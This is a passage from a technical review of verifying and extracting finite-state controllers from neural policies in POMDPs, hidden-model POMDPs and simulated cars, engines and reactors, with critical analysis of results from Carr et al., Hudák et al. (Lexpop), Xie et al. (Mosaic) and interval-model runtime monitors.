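Some requirements need memory of their own. To keep returning to both A and B, a robot has to remember where it is going next. If it cannot see its exact position, it also has to work out where it is. The network uses the same hidden state for both, so when it fails, it is hard to tell whether the remembered destination or the estimated position was wrong.

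In 2021 Carr and colleagues tested a variant that separates the two. They translate the requirement into a deterministic Rabin automaton, a finite machine that reads the labels along a run and tracks progress. The automaton has pairs of state sets (L, K), and a run satisfies the requirement if, for at least one pair, it visits L infinitely often and K only finitely often. For the robot, the automaton's states might include "heading for A" and "heading for B".

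PRISM combines a model with such an automaton when it checks an LTL formula, but Carr and colleagues combine them earlier, before they generate any training data. Each state of the combined model is a pair of an environment state and an automaton state, so a grid with 100 cells and an automaton with two states give up to 200 pairs. The requirement then becomes to reach a region where the robot can keep satisfying it forever, and the teacher learns to reach that region. The counterexamples also become more detailed. A cell next to an obstacle might be critical when the robot is heading for B, because its route passes the obstacle, and harmless when it is heading for A.

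The gains are modest and mostly in small problems. The success probability rises from 0.80 to 0.85 on Slippery(4), where PRISM-POMDP reaches 0.90, and from 0.89 to 0.91 on Slippery(5), where PRISM-POMDP reaches 0.93. On Delivery(5), the average number of steps falls from 8.13 to 8.04. Navigation does not benefit, because reaching a goal without a collision is already a simple reachability problem and the automaton adds nothing useful.

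Carr and colleagues report about 150% extra computing time, but their table shows increases of 11% to 132% on the Delivery and Slippery problems. The automaton's size may also grow doubly exponentially with the number of basic facts in the formula. On Navigation(30), the variant ran out of time, while the ordinary method finished.

### Results

The table compares handcrafted and extracted memory, using the 2020 figures. Navigation results are probabilities of success, so higher is better. Maze and Grid results are average numbers of steps, so lower is better. The last column gives the best result from PRISM-POMDP or SolvePOMDP.

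| Problem | Handcrafted | Nodes | Extracted | Nodes | Solver |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Navigation(4) | 0.92 | 8 | 0.92 | 8 | 0.93 |
| Navigation(5) | 0.92 | 8 | 0.95 | 8 | out of memory |
| Navigation(20) | 0.96 | 4 | 0.98 | 9 | out of memory |
| Maze(1) | 4.31 | 2 | 4.33 | 2 | 4.30 |
| Maze(5) | 14.40 | 6 | 13.29 | 3 | 12.04 |
| Maze(10) | 100.21 | 11 | 23.02 | 5 | out of memory |
| Grid(5) | 6.62 | 4 | 5.91 | 9 | 5.42 |
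| Grid(25) | 531.05 | 24 | 35.32 | 16 | out of memory |

Extraction helps most on the larger mazes and grids, where a handcrafted memory rule devised for small cases performs poorly. The gap on Maze(10) is wide partly because the handcrafted rule does so badly there, although it took only 22.34 steps on Maze(6). No solver finished Maze(10), so nobody knows how far 23.02 is from the optimum.

On Navigation, the differences are small. Extraction gains three percentage points on the 5×5 grid and two on the 20×20 grid, where the training data came from a smaller grid. The 10×10 result is uncertain because Carr and colleagues list a probability of 0.90 in 2020 and 0.85 in 2021, with the same running time of 2,561.02 seconds. The handcrafted four-node controller also reached 0.85, so if the later figure is correct, extraction gained nothing on this grid.

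In 2020 they described their results as within 2% of the optimum. This is true for several small problems, but the extracted controllers need about 10% more steps than SolvePOMDP's on Maze(5) and 9% more on Grid(5). In RockSample, extraction does worse than handcrafted memory on all three maps. On the 5×5 map it gets a reward of 15.00, compared with 18.40 for handcrafted memory and 19.23 for the solver.

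Adding memory nodes stops improving performance at six to eight nodes in most of the problems, and at about two in Navigation(4). Carr and colleagues therefore set the usual limit at eight. They suggest that analysing the task first could allow a lower limit and save time.

For Navigation(5), which took 312 seconds in total, they also break down the running time:

| Step | Time (s) | Share |
|---|---|---|
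| Training and retraining the network | 205.77 | 66.0% |
| Extracting the controller and applying it to the POMDP | 80.21 | 25.7% |
| Finding counterexamples and testing entropy | 7.05 | 2.2% |
| Model checking | 2.23 | 0.7% |

On a model of this size, exact checking takes almost no time compared with learning, but its share of the time increases as models grow. Carr and colleagues attribute the failure on Navigation(40) mainly to the time needed to build and check the induced chain, which takes much longer beyond a million states.

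*Formal Methods for Autonomous Systems* illustrates its method with a driving case study. A car crosses a small city and can see only the traffic lights directly ahead, while a pedestrian moves at random and ignores the lights. The car must not drive straight ahead twice in a row when the pedestrian is within one space. Finding a controller took 475 seconds for a 3×3 city, with 26,244 states, but exceeded the time limit for a 4×4 city, with 6.4 million states. The case study also runs the computed policies in CARLA, a realistic driving simulator, and shows one path that breaks the rule and one that follows it. It gives no violation rate in CARLA, so the probabilities computed on the grid can't be compared with results in the simulator.

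### Does the counterexample data help?

Carr and colleagues follow the retraining over ten rounds on Navigation(5), Slippery(5) and RockSample[4, 4]. As in 2019, the number of critical states falls as performance rises, and they take this as evidence that the retraining works. There is little further improvement after about eight rounds.

The fall in the number of critical states adds little information beyond the rise in the success rate, because both come from the same model-checking results. A state is critical when its success probability is too low, so there will usually be fewer critical states if success becomes more likely across the model.

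More importantly, the 2020 and 2021 papers, like the 2019 one, never compare counterexample data with an equal amount of ordinary extra data. In the entropy experiment, the training set for Navigation(5) grows a hundredfold, which would probably make the network more decisive almost regardless of where the runs start.

The results don't isolate the effect of the linear program either. In 2020, Carr and colleagues described retraining on runs of the original teacher, started from critical states. In 2021, they first adjusted the teacher's action probabilities with the linear program. Yet for the Maze, Grid and Navigation problems in both papers, they listed the same running times and, except on Navigation(10), the same values.

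There is good reason to expect counterexample data to be better, because it contains many more examples of rare dangerous situations. If a situation comes up in one run out of 1,000, 10,000 ordinary runs contain about ten examples of it, while 10,000 runs that start in that situation contain 10,000. But this also distorts the frequencies from which the network learns. A driver trained mostly on cases where a car is hidden behind the truck may expect one every time and never overtake. An experiment with equal amounts of both kinds of data would show which effect is stronger.

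## Training against the worst-case model found by verification

Lexpop, by Hudák and colleagues, starts with a set of environments in which the controller might have to work, uses verification to find the one where the controller does worst, and trains the network in that environment. Carr and colleagues instead send critical states back to the network.

Only the version of Lexpop for sets of environments has this loop. For a single POMDP, Lexpop computes the extracted controller's value once and does not retrain if the value is poor.

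### Hidden-model POMDPs

A hidden-model POMDP is a finite set of POMDPs with the same states, initial state, actions and observations. Each member i has its own transition function Tᵢ and reward function Rᵢ. One member is the real environment and stays the same throughout a run, but the controller does not know which one it is. Any controller that can run in one member can run in all of them. Its robust value is its value in the worst member:

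J(π) = minᵢ Vᵢ(π)

Here Vᵢ(π) is either the probability of reaching a target in member i or the expected total reward before reaching it.

The definition comes from *Robust Finite-Memory Policy Gradients for Hidden-Model POMDPs* (Galesloot, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2025). In the paper's example, a robot crosses a small grid with an obstacle in one of three places. The robot cannot see its own position, only whether there is an obstacle in its row, and wind sometimes pushes it south. A controller optimised for one placement hits the obstacle at least once on average in some other placement. A controller with two memory nodes, optimised for all three placements, uses its memory to infer the placement and has at most about a 2% chance of a hit in any of them.

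*Multi-Environment POMDPs* (Bovy, Probine et al., 2025) studies essentially the same model under another name, and notes that such sets of environments can arise when experts disagree about how to model a problem. The older robust POMDPs give a range for each probability instead of a list of environments. Methods for them typically let the environment change within these ranges at every step, which is too cautious for a rock that never moves.

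The models in the set have no probabilities, so a single far-fetched one can determine the robust value. If an engineer adds a road completely covered in ice, the best controller may drive very slowly on dry roads too, at least until it can tell dry roads from icy ones.

### Training the network

Hudák and colleagues train an LSTM with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a standard reinforcement learning algorithm that limits how far each update can change the policy. The network learns from its own runs, without the teacher that Carr and colleagues use, which sees the full state. It can therefore in principle discover actions whose only benefit is to gain information. Storm reads the model, and a purpose-built simulator runs 256 copies of it in parallel.

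The training reward differs from the quantity that the model checker later computes. In tasks that require reaching a target, Hudák and colleagues give a reward of 40 for success and no penalty for failure, because penalties made the policies too cautious. They also discount rewards by a factor of 0.995 per step, because training without a discount was unstable. A reward 600 steps away therefore counts for about 5% of its value. These choices can lead to a worse controller but not to a wrong result, because the final check uses the original requirement.

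### Two ways to extract a controller

Both extraction methods learn from about a million recorded steps of observations and actions.

Alergia, a 1994 algorithm for learning automata, first arranges the recorded histories in a tree that branches wherever two histories differ. It then merges nodes whose recorded futures look alike. Suppose a driving network braked 48 times out of 100 after one history and 52 out of 100 after another. A statistical test cannot distinguish these rates, so Alergia merges the two nodes if their later behaviour also matches. It would not merge them if the rates were 90 and 50 out of 100. The merged nodes become the controller's memory. If the network behaves exactly like some finite-state controller, Alergia converges to that controller as the data grows, but users cannot set the number of nodes in advance.

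The other method, which Hudák and colleagues introduce and call SIG, trains a second network whose memory is a choice among a fixed number of nodes. Unlike the quantised bottleneck of Koul and colleagues, SIG has one output per node, so ten outputs mean at most ten nodes. For each step, the network computes a vector p with one score per node, and the finished controller draws its next node with probabilities Softmax(p). Gradient descent cannot pass through a random draw, so during training SIG uses a smooth substitute:

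y = Softmax((p + g) / τ)

The vector g is random noise from a Gumbel distribution. When the temperature τ is high, y is a blend of several nodes. As τ approaches zero, y approaches a single node, drawn with the right probabilities. Hudák and colleagues lower τ gradually during training.

They then query the trained SIG network for every pair of node and observation, so the table has no gaps. Entries for pairs that never appeared in the recorded runs are guesses, but the model checker includes their effects in its analysis.

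Hudák and colleagues also tried training a SIG network directly with PPO, which would have made extraction unnecessary. Its discrete memory hampered exploration, and it learned much more slowly than the LSTM.

### Finding the worst environment

Combining the controller with each member induces a Markov chain. Checking these chains one by one is simple but slow when there are thousands of members and the loop repeats the search in every round. Galesloot and colleagues instead use a tool called PAYNT to exploit what the members have in common.

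For each state and action, the method groups the members in which the action has the same effect. At the start of the obstacle grid, every action has the same effect in all three members, so one version of each is enough. In a cell that contains the obstacle in only one member, each action has two versions, one with a penalty of 100 and one without. The result is an MDP in which the only choice left is which version of each action applies, because the controller has already fixed the robot's actions.

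Solving this MDP for its lowest value gives a bound on the worst case. The bound may be too pessimistic, because the MDP can use one member's version of an action now and another member's later. If all the choices fit a single member, that member is the worst one. Otherwise the search can split the set and repeat, discarding any part whose bound is no worse than the value of a member it has already checked. *Shepherding Hordes of Markov Chains* (2019) introduced this refinement for families of Markov chains. *Inductive Synthesis for Probabilistic Programs Reaches New Horizons* (Andriushchenko, Češka and colleagues, 2021) added counterexamples that rule out many members at once.

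### Returning it to training

The loop for a hidden-model POMDP has four steps.

1. Train the network on the environments in a buffer, which initially holds a few random members (six in most experiments).
2. Extract a finite-state controller.
3. Use PAYNT to compute its robust value and find its worst member.
4. Add that member to the buffer and go back to step 1, keeping the network's weights.

Training concentrates on the newest environment. Each environment gets 0.4 times as many of the 256 simulators as the one added after it, so with three environments the shares are about 164, 66 and 26. An environment added six rounds ago would get less than one simulator, so the network may forget how to handle it. If that environment becomes the worst case again, PAYNT will find it and put it back into training.

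Training runs that start from critical states overrepresent rare dangers. They also lack the history that would normally lead to those states, which matters for a network with memory. Lexpop avoids both problems by feeding back a whole environment and starting every run from the initial state, so within each environment the network encounters situations as often as its own behaviour leads to them.

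The disadvantage is that an environment does not show which decision went wrong, so the network has to learn this from its rewards. A failure that is rare even in the worst environment also stays rare in the training runs. A system could use both kinds of feedback by searching the worst environment for critical states.

Unlike a counterexample, a worst environment exists even when the controller meets its requirement. Lexpop continues training to raise the robust value until time runs out, rather than stopping at a threshold.

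### Results for single environments

Hudák and colleagues compare Lexpop with SAYNT, a solver that combines a search over finite-state controllers with a partial exploration of beliefs. They could not get the 2021 system of Carr and colleagues to run, so they do not compare Lexpop with it directly. They gave SAYNT 30 minutes per problem. Lexpop took about 23 minutes for training and two to eight for extraction, on a computer with 32 GB of memory.

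Higher values are better for every benchmark in the table. The values for the last three benchmarks are probabilities of reaching a target, and the rest are expected rewards. The Lexpop figures are averages over the middle half of ten runs. The network's value comes from simulation.

| Benchmark | States | SAYNT | Network | Alergia (nodes) | SIG (3 nodes) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| maze-10 | 4,800 | 8.59 | 8.86 | 8.52 (20) | 8.54 |
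| rocks-16 | 11,000 | −36.91 | −48.17 | −51.49 (6) | −48.70 |
| network-3-8-20 | 17,000 | −10.45 | −7.36 | −8.07 (5) | −7.70 |
| network-5-10-8 | 117,000 | −16.12 | −12.56 | −13.76 (11) | −12.71 |
| intercept-16 | 130,000 | 0.80 | 1.00 | 0.98 (6) | 0.99 |
| evade-n17 | 314,000 | 0.58 | 0.85 | 0.85 (4) | 0.84 |
| drone-2-8-1 | 520,000 | 0.40 | 0.61 | 0.58 (5) | 0.58 |

On the five largest problems, all ten runs beat SAYNT with either extraction method, since the reported significance level of 0.00098 is 1/2¹⁰. All ten lost to SAYNT on rocks-16, mainly because the network itself was already far behind before extraction. SIG does about as well as Alergia or better with fewer nodes, and Alergia's larger controllers took up to six times as long to verify.

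The gap between the network and the SIG controller is small, at most 0.03 for the three probabilities and under 5% for the rewards. The work of Carr and colleagues lacks this measurement, but the measurement has two weaknesses. First, the policies being compared differ slightly. During training and simulation, the simulator replaces any action that is illegal in the current state with a random legal one, while the extraction data comes from a version of the network that cannot choose illegal actions. Second, similar values do not imply similar behaviour, since two controllers can reach a target equally often by different routes and fail in different places.

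### Results for sets of environments

The table compares average robust values with those of rfPG, the algorithm that Galesloot and colleagues published with their definition. rfPG also trains against the worst member that PAYNT finds, but it directly adjusts the probabilities of a finite-state controller instead of using a neural network. Each method had one hour, and higher values are better.

| Benchmark | Members | States | rfPG | Alergia (nodes) | SIG (nodes) |
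|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| rover | 6,000 | 86 | 299.24 | 290.17 (7.7) | 294.68 (2.8) |
| obstacles-8-5 | 12,000 | 380 | −205.05 | −225.98 (2.5) | −218.29 (2.9) |
| network | 140 | 4,000 | 3.51 | 3.76 (4.3) | 3.78 (3.0) |
| avoid | 1,600 | 13,000 | −174.23 | −161.01 (6.6) | −163.15 (3.0) |
| drone-2-6-1 | 3,200 | 44,000 | 0.01 | 0.59 (7.5) | 0.59 (10.0) |
| avoid-large | 7,056 | 45,000 | −228.42 | −172.80 (4.4) | −170.53 (8.8) |
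| moving_obstacles | 400 | 262,000 | −2,113.79 | −158.98 (10.1) | −86.86 (5.2) |

The number of states matters more than the number of members. rfPG does better on the two smallest models, even though one of them has 12,000 members, because its exact gradients take little computation there. On the drone and moving-obstacle models, these gradients took so much computation that Hudák and colleagues had to limit rfPG to a single memory node. The huge differences on these two models therefore show that rfPG does not scale, but they are weak evidence of how good its controllers would be with more memory and time.

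Extraction is harder for sets of environments, because the controller's memory has to track both the hidden state and which environment it is in. On avoid-large, the gap between the network and the controller widened as the network improved. Hudák and colleagues trained a similar surrogate without the ten-node memory limit, and it matched the network. They conclude that the limit caused the gap. But their plots compare the network's average over the buffered environments with the controller's worst case over the whole set, so some gap would remain even if extraction were perfect.

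They also tested whether the feedback itself helps, a comparison that Carr and colleagues never made. On drone-2-6-1, they replaced the worst member with a random one and left the rest of the loop unchanged. Training became unstable, and the controller's robust value was much lower than with the worst member. Galesloot and colleagues had found the same for rfPG on a power-management problem with 131,000 members, but on a problem with only 140, random choice did almost as well. A small random sample of a small set probably includes the difficult members.

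### What the method guarantees

The extracted controller's expected performance is guaranteed to be at least as good as the robust value in every environment in the set, including the real one if it is in the set. As with Carr and colleagues, the guarantee does not cover the network. Galesloot's AIhub article *Learning robust controllers that work across many partially observable environments* (2025) notes that the evidence for rfPG comes from simulated problems with discrete states, while real deployments involve continuous ones.

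It also doesn't show how close the controller is to the best possible one. With no time limit, whether any controller reaches a given robust value is undecidable, even for a single POMDP. With a fixed number of steps, the problem is decidable, and *Multi-Environment POMDPs with Finite-Horizon Objectives* (2026) shows that it is in PSPACE, the class of problems solvable with polynomial memory, as it is for a single POMDP.

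The training loop is not guaranteed to converge. Galesloot, Suilen and colleagues (2024), in *Pessimistic Iterative Planning for Robust POMDPs*, give two conditions under which such a loop reaches a local optimum: each new controller must outperform the previous one, and the selected environment must be the worst one for that controller. They state that their own algorithm has no formal guarantee of improvement because it trains a recurrent network, and the same applies to Lexpop. PAYNT satisfies the second condition for the extracted controller, but if that controller does not match the network, the worst environment may reflect a flaw that the network does not have. The network then trains for a round on a problem it had already solved.

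The loop can fail to settle even with perfect extraction. For example, a robot must turn left or right with no clue about which is correct. The goal is on the left in environment A and on the right in B. Turning left with probability q succeeds with probability q in A and 1 − q in B, so the best worst-case success probability is 0.5, at q = 0.5. If A was added last and B just before it, A gets about 71% of the simulators. The average reward is then highest at q = 1, which makes B the worst case. When the loop adds B to the buffer again, training pushes q back towards 0.

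Short training rounds limit these swings, and some rounds may produce a controller close to q = 0.5, so it matters which controller the loop returns. rfPG keeps the best controller found so far, because the robust value of its controllers can also fall from one step to the next. The published pseudocode for Lexpop returns the last controller, although every round already computes the value needed to pick the best.

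## Mosaic: fitting a decision process to simulation traces of cars, engines and reactors

Carr et al. and Hudák et al. start from a finite model of the environment, so their surrogates only have to replace the network. Engineers who design a car or a chemical plant often have only a simulator, which computes continuous speeds, distances and temperatures but has no table of transition probabilities. *Mosaic* (Xie, Song et al., 2023) records runs from such simulators and fits an MDP to the network and its environment together.

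They use three simulated systems:

- **Cruise control**, from the software company MathWorks. The controller sets a car's acceleration to hold a target speed while keeping a safe distance from the car ahead.
- **Fuel control**, from Toyota. The controller sets the fuel injection so that the ratio of air to fuel stays near a reference value while the pedal angle and engine speed change.
- **A chemical reactor**, also from MathWorks. The controller moves the concentration of a chemical to a new level and must be close to it by the end of the run.

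There are nine neural controllers. Five learned through reinforcement learning, using DDPG, SAC and TD3. The other four, a DNN1 and a DNN2 for each of the two vehicle systems, learned from data produced by conventional controllers.

### Scoring how safe a run is

Signal temporal logic (STL) resembles LTL but applies to continuous signals and attaches time intervals to its operators. The formula □[0,30](speed ≤ 60) requires a car to stay at or below 60 km/h for 30 seconds. Besides being true or false, an STL formula has a robustness score, which measures by how much a run satisfies or violates it. For this formula the score is

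min (60 − speed(t)) over all times t from 0 to 30

Under a 60 km/h limit, a car that peaks at 57 km/h scores 3, and one that peaks at 62 scores −2. A negative score means a violation. In more complex formulas, "and" takes the lower of two scores, "or" takes the higher, "not" reverses the sign, and "eventually" takes the maximum over its interval.

For cruise control, the score used to assign the labels is the distance to the car ahead minus a required distance. The required distance is the safe distance plus 1.4 times the car's own speed, to allow for braking. Fuel control requires the air-to-fuel ratio to stay within 10% of its reference value.

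### From traces to a surrogate

Xie and colleagues build a separate surrogate for each controller.

1. They simulate 20,000 runs with random inputs, such as random behaviour by the car ahead, and record the states, actions and robustness scores.
2. They reduce each state to three numbers by principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which the recorded states vary most.
3. They divide each of the three dimensions into 10 equal intervals. This gives up to 1,000 cells, and each cell that contains recorded states becomes a state of the MDP.
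4. They keep only the integer part of each action, so accelerations of 1.2 and 1.9 both become 1.
5. They estimate the transition probabilities by counting.
6. They label a cell unsafe if the worst score recorded in it is negative or below a chosen margin.
7. Where the scores in a cell vary too much, they train a support vector machine, a classifier that finds a boundary between two groups of points. They use this boundary to separate safe from unsafe states and then rebuild the MDP.

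The formula in step 5 is

ρ(s, a, s′) = N(s, a, s′) / N(s, a)

N(s, a) is the number of times the system was in cell s and the network chose an action that rounds to a. N(s, a, s′) is the number of those times in which the next state was in cell s′. This is the same counting as in the earlier car example, done separately for each action.

Much of the randomness in the surrogate comes from the grid. In the underlying model, the exact state and action determine the next state, but each grid cell contains many exact states, some closer to danger than others. *Data-driven memory-dependent abstractions of dynamical systems* (Jungers, 2022) describes a similar construction as turning uncertainty about the dynamics into transition probabilities. The probabilities also depend on the random inputs in step 1, so a 10% risk in the surrogate means a 10% risk in real traffic only if real drivers behave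 like the random ones.

Principal component analysis keeps what varies most, regardless of how much it matters for safety. If the distance to the car ahead varies by 100 metres and the closing speed by only a few metres per second, the analysis may largely discard the closing speed unless someone rescales the variables first.

The surrogates are small. One for the reactor has 323 states and 2,087 transitions, and the one for the SAC cruise controller has 1,507 states and 23,396 transitions. The SAC surrogate has more states than the original grid has cells, presumably because of the splitting in step 7.

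### What label agreement measures

To test the surrogates, Xie and colleagues sampled 1,000 traces for each and compared every recorded state's label, based on that state's own score, with the label of its grid cell. The labels agreed for 86.0% of states in cruise control and for more than 99.9% in each of the other two systems. The researchers suggest that agreement is lower in cruise control because its states have more dimensions, so the grid needs more tuning.

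The high figures are less impressive than they look because violations are rare. When Xie and colleagues later used random simulation to search for violations of the 10% fuel limit, only six of 30 attempts on the DNN1 controller succeeded, after about 50 simulations each on average. At most about 2% of random simulations therefore contain a violation. A surrogate that labelled every cell safe would agree with at least 98% of the recorded states, and probably far more, since a violation may last only a moment.

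Label agreement also doesn't test the transition probabilities. Replacing every probability in the surrogate with a random number would leave the agreement unchanged. A better test would check the surrogate's predictions against new traces, which the simulator could supply. For example, among the moments when the surrogate gives a 30% chance of reaching an unsafe cell within ten steps, the system should become unsafe within ten steps about 30% of the time.

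### Handing control to a conventional controller

The first use of the surrogate is a monitor that runs alongside the network. Every five seconds of simulated time, it finds the cell that contains the current state and has PRISM check the query

P>0.8(◇<10 unsafe)

The monitor checks whether the probability of reaching an unsafe cell in fewer than ten steps exceeds 80%. If it does, a conventional controller takes over. Otherwise the network stays in control. The next check comes five seconds later. If each step lasts less than about half a second, ten steps do not cover that interval, and the monitor can miss dangers that develop before the next check.

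The table shows the share of time steps that met a safety condition and a performance condition, averaged over 100 random simulations. For cruise control, safety means keeping the safe distance and performance means staying close to the target speed.

| System and controller | Safety alone | Safety with monitor | Performance alone | Performance with monitor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cruise, DDPG | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.29 | 0.31 |
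| Cruise, SAC | 0.93 | 0.96 | 0.94 | 0.94 |
| Cruise, TD3 | 0.85 | 0.92 | 0.94 | 0.96 |
| Cruise, DNN1 | 0.51 | 0.98 | 0.91 | 0.64 |
| Cruise, DNN2 | 0.53 | 0.97 | 0.82 | 0.69 |
| Cruise, conventional | 0.97 | | 0.65 | |
| Fuel, DNN1 | 0.84 | 0.76 | 0.77 | 0.67 |
| Fuel, DNN2 | 0.79 | 0.70 | 0.69 | 0.60 |
| Fuel, conventional | 0.72 | | 0.61 | |
| Reactor, DDPG | 0.84 | 1.00 | 0.70 | 1.00 |
| Reactor, TD3 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.96 | 1.00 |

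The largest gain in safety, from 0.51 to 0.98 for DNN1 in cruise control, provides little evidence about the surrogate. With the monitor, the car's scores are almost the same as those of the conventional controller on its own, so the monitor may have handed control to that controller most of the time. Xie and colleagues do not report how often it switched.

The TD3 result is better evidence because the monitor raised safety from 0.85 to 0.92 while performance stayed far above the conventional controller's 0.65. Constant handovers could not have achieved this, so the monitor must have timed them reasonably well.

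In fuel control, the monitor made the system less safe. Xie and colleagues explain that switching to the conventional controller does not help there because it is worse than the networks. With DNN2, the monitored system scored 0.700, below both the network alone (0.786) and the conventional controller alone (0.718). This could be chance, or switching back and forth could disturb the engine.

The drop in safety implies that the monitor often switched to the fallback, which a weak fallback does not explain. Deviations of more than 10%, which define an unsafe label, are rare in random simulations, so most of the alarms must have been false unless the monitoring experiment used different labels. The experiment also counts a time step as safe only if the deviation is at most 2%, so the monitor was predicting a different event from the one used to score it.

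Checking the surrogate took 0.10 seconds per query on average, compared with 35.75 seconds for a simulation. Even for the fastest simulation, a query added only about 3% to the simulation time. A car could run the monitor while driving, at one query every five seconds.

### Searching for inputs that cause a violation

The second use is falsification, a search for an input that makes the simulated system violate its requirement. In cruise control, the input is the behaviour of the car ahead. The simulator confirms each violation, so the results contain no spurious counterexamples from the surrogate.

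The search keeps a queue of promising inputs, which starts with random ones, and repeats the following steps until it finds a violation or runs out of time:

1. Take the input at the front of the queue, simulate it and compute its robustness score. A negative score ends the search.
2. Otherwise, take the state that the simulation reached after five seconds and check the monitor's query from there. If the surrogate predicts danger, add the input to the back of the queue.
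3. Use hill climbing, which makes small changes and follows those that lower the score, to generate further inputs from this one. Treat each of them in the same way, up to a fixed number, before returning to the queue.

The check selects the starting points for later hill climbing, which otherwise tends to get stuck where no small change lowers the score further. It runs after the simulation, so bad inputs still have to be simulated.

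Xie and colleagues compare Mosaic with random search, the established tool Breach, and a variant of Mosaic that fills the queue with random inputs instead of those the model checker selects. They made 30 attempts per method on each of 16 problems and count Mosaic as the best on 13, including problems where it tied on successes but needed fewer simulations. The table gives the number of successful attempts on the ten cruise-control problems. "Distance" means keeping the required distance throughout, and "recovery" means restoring it within five seconds whenever the car gets too close.

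| Controller and requirement | Random | Breach | Random queue | Mosaic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DDPG, distance | 0 | 0 | 9 | 4 |
| SAC, distance | 6 | 9 | 15 | 15 |
| TD3, distance | 10 | 18 | 11 | 22 |
| DNN1, distance | 5 | 0 | 10 | 14 |
| DNN2, distance | 2 | 4 | 19 | 20 |
| DDPG, recovery | 0 | 8 | 4 | 9 |
| SAC, recovery | 0 | 12 | 7 | 11 |
| TD3, recovery | 1 | 14 | 10 | 16 |
| DNN1, recovery | 0 | 0 | 9 | 11 |
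| DNN2, recovery | 0 | 21 | 18 | 22 |
| Total out of 300 | 24 | 86 | 112 | 144 |

Mosaic clearly beats random search and Breach overall, although three of its wins in the table are by a single attempt. It can also be slow, averaging 281 seconds per successful search on the TD3 distance problem, against 39 for Breach.

The evidence that the surrogate itself helps, which comes from comparing Mosaic with the random queue, is weaker. For the DDPG, SAC and TD3 controllers, the published average times and simulation counts for the random queue on the distance problems are identical to Mosaic's on the recovery problems, with SAC and TD3 swapped. This looks like a copying error, so some of these results may be wrong. On the four DNN problems, which are unaffected, Mosaic succeeded in 67 of 120 attempts and the random queue in 56, a difference that could easily be chance. On one fuel-control problem,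 the random queue succeeded 19 times and Mosaic 12.

The inputs that cause violations would be natural data for retraining the network, but Xie and colleagues leave it unchanged. They name fault localisation, debugging and repair as future work.

### Cells without the Markov property

A system has the Markov property if only its current state affects what comes next. In *Memory-dependent abstractions of stochastic systems through the lens of transfer operators*, Banse, Delimpaltadakis and colleagues (2025) explain that the cells of a grid generally do not have this property, even if the system's exact states do.

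In their example, a point moves around a circle by 90 to 108 degrees at each step. Suppose a small cell covers 120 degrees of the circle and a large cell covers the other 240. A point that has just left the small cell is at most 108 degrees into the large one, and at most 216 degrees in after another step, so it cannot return to the small cell on that step. But a chain fitted to a long recording contains only the average rate of leaving the large cell, about 41% per step if all step lengths in the range are equally likely. It therefore gives this impossible return a probability of about 41%.

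The same can happen on a road, where a car might enter a cell because it is approaching a truck quickly or because it is already braking and falling back. If the grid does not separate these cases, the surrogate averages them, overestimating the danger for the braking car and underestimating it for the approaching one. Splitting cells into safe and unsafe parts helps only if the two cases differ in their current scores.

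Banse and colleagues add memory, so that each state of the surrogate is a sequence of recent cells. They also bound the difference between the distribution of the true system's state and the surrogate's approximation of it. The bound assumes that the system settles into the same long-run behaviour wherever it starts, which is not true of a trip that may end in either arrival or a crash. Memory can also greatly increase the number of states, since 1,000 cells give up to a million sequences of two, and many of these would have few or no recorded examples. Jungers still regards memory as crucial for probabilistic models built from data, and adds it gradually through a sequence of larger chains.

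### Actions that the network would not take

Because the surrogate is an MDP, its probabilities depend on how the model checker chooses actions. Suppose the recordings contain 100 visits to a cell. The network braked in 98 of them, and an unsafe cell followed five times. It coasted in the other two, and an unsafe cell followed both times. An unsafe cell therefore followed 7% of all visits. In the MDP, the probability is about 5% if the checker always chooses braking and 100% if it always chooses coasting.

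By the usual convention, P>0.8 holds in an MDP only if the probability exceeds 0.8 for every way of choosing the actions. The monitor would then raise an alarm only when even the safest choice is dangerous, which may be too late. If it instead uses the highest probability, the two visits with coasting are enough to trigger an alarm. Xie and colleagues do not state which probability they use. The many handovers in fuel control would be consistent with using the highest, but errors in the transition probabilities could also explain them.

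Counting moves regardless of action, as in the car example, would avoid this by giving a Markov chain that includes the network's own choices. An MDP has the advantage of separating those choices from their effects. After retraining, the network might coast more often, but coasting in a given cell would probably have similar effects, so some of the old data would remain useful. Mosaic never retrains the network, so it does not use this advantage.

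### Replacing estimates with intervals

Two visits are far too few to establish that coasting is always dangerous, but the formula for ρ gives 100% whether it is based on two records or 2,000. In *Learning Robust Markov Models for Safe Runtime Monitoring*, Skurka, Junges and colleagues (2026) instead learn an interval for each probability. Their interval hidden Markov model is a Markov chain whose transition probabilities are given as intervals and whose states the monitor cannot observe directly. The monitor receives only observations, such as the apparent position of a vehicle on a runway as a plane comes in to land.

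Each interval starts almost as wide as possible, for example from 0.01 to 0.99. If new data contain N visits to a state and k of them lead to a given next state, both ends of the interval move according to

new bound = (n · old bound + k) / (n + N)

Here n is the weight of earlier evidence, which grows by N after each update. In the earlier car example, five of the 100 visits to the "close" state led to a crash. With n = 10, these data give an interval from 0.046 to 0.135 for the crash probability. Two visits without a crash would give 0.008 to 0.825, whereas dividing crashes by visits would give zero. The method keeps a high and a low value of n and uses the low one when new data conflict with the current interval, so that those data have more effect.

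The monitor then computes the highest risk that any model within the intervals assigns to the observations so far. If the true probabilities lie within the intervals, this risk is never lower than the risk computed from the true probabilities. The intervals converge to the true probabilities as the data grow, but may not contain them when data are limited. *Pick-to-Learn for Systems and Control* (2025) notes that standard methods for building interval models from data construct the intervals to contain the true values with high confidence. *DARSY* (2026) presents a tool that builds interval models from simulator data and certifies a minimum probability of meeting the requirement, but it does this for a new policy that it computes, not for an existing network.

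Skurka and colleagues also choose where to collect more data. They compute the lowest and highest risk for a set of test traces, and where the two are far apart, they run more simulations from nearby states. On one problem with two robots, this produced an equally good monitor after exploring about two-thirds as many states, but it made little difference on a small airport problem.

They tested the monitors on finite models with known probabilities, where they could calculate the ideal monitor's answer. On another version of the robot problem, a monitor based on simple counts underestimated the risk for almost half of the traces, usually by a small amount. The interval monitor almost always overestimated it. They also built a problem with dangerous regions that simulations rarely reach, and on that problem the count-based monitor sometimes rated a high risk as low. The interval monitor took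 20 milliseconds per estimate, which would still be fast enough for a check every five seconds, while the count-based monitor took 1.8. However, on the largest problem that finished within 12 hours, every learned monitor's estimates were far from the ideal ones.

The convergence guarantee assumes that the learner is given the true set of states. When Skurka and colleagues withheld some of the variables in a snakes-and-ladders game, the interval monitor underestimated the risk for a significant number of traces. Mosaic's grid cells also leave out part of the state. Intervals would protect against having too few records of a cell, but not against a cell that mixes a braking car with one that is about to crash.

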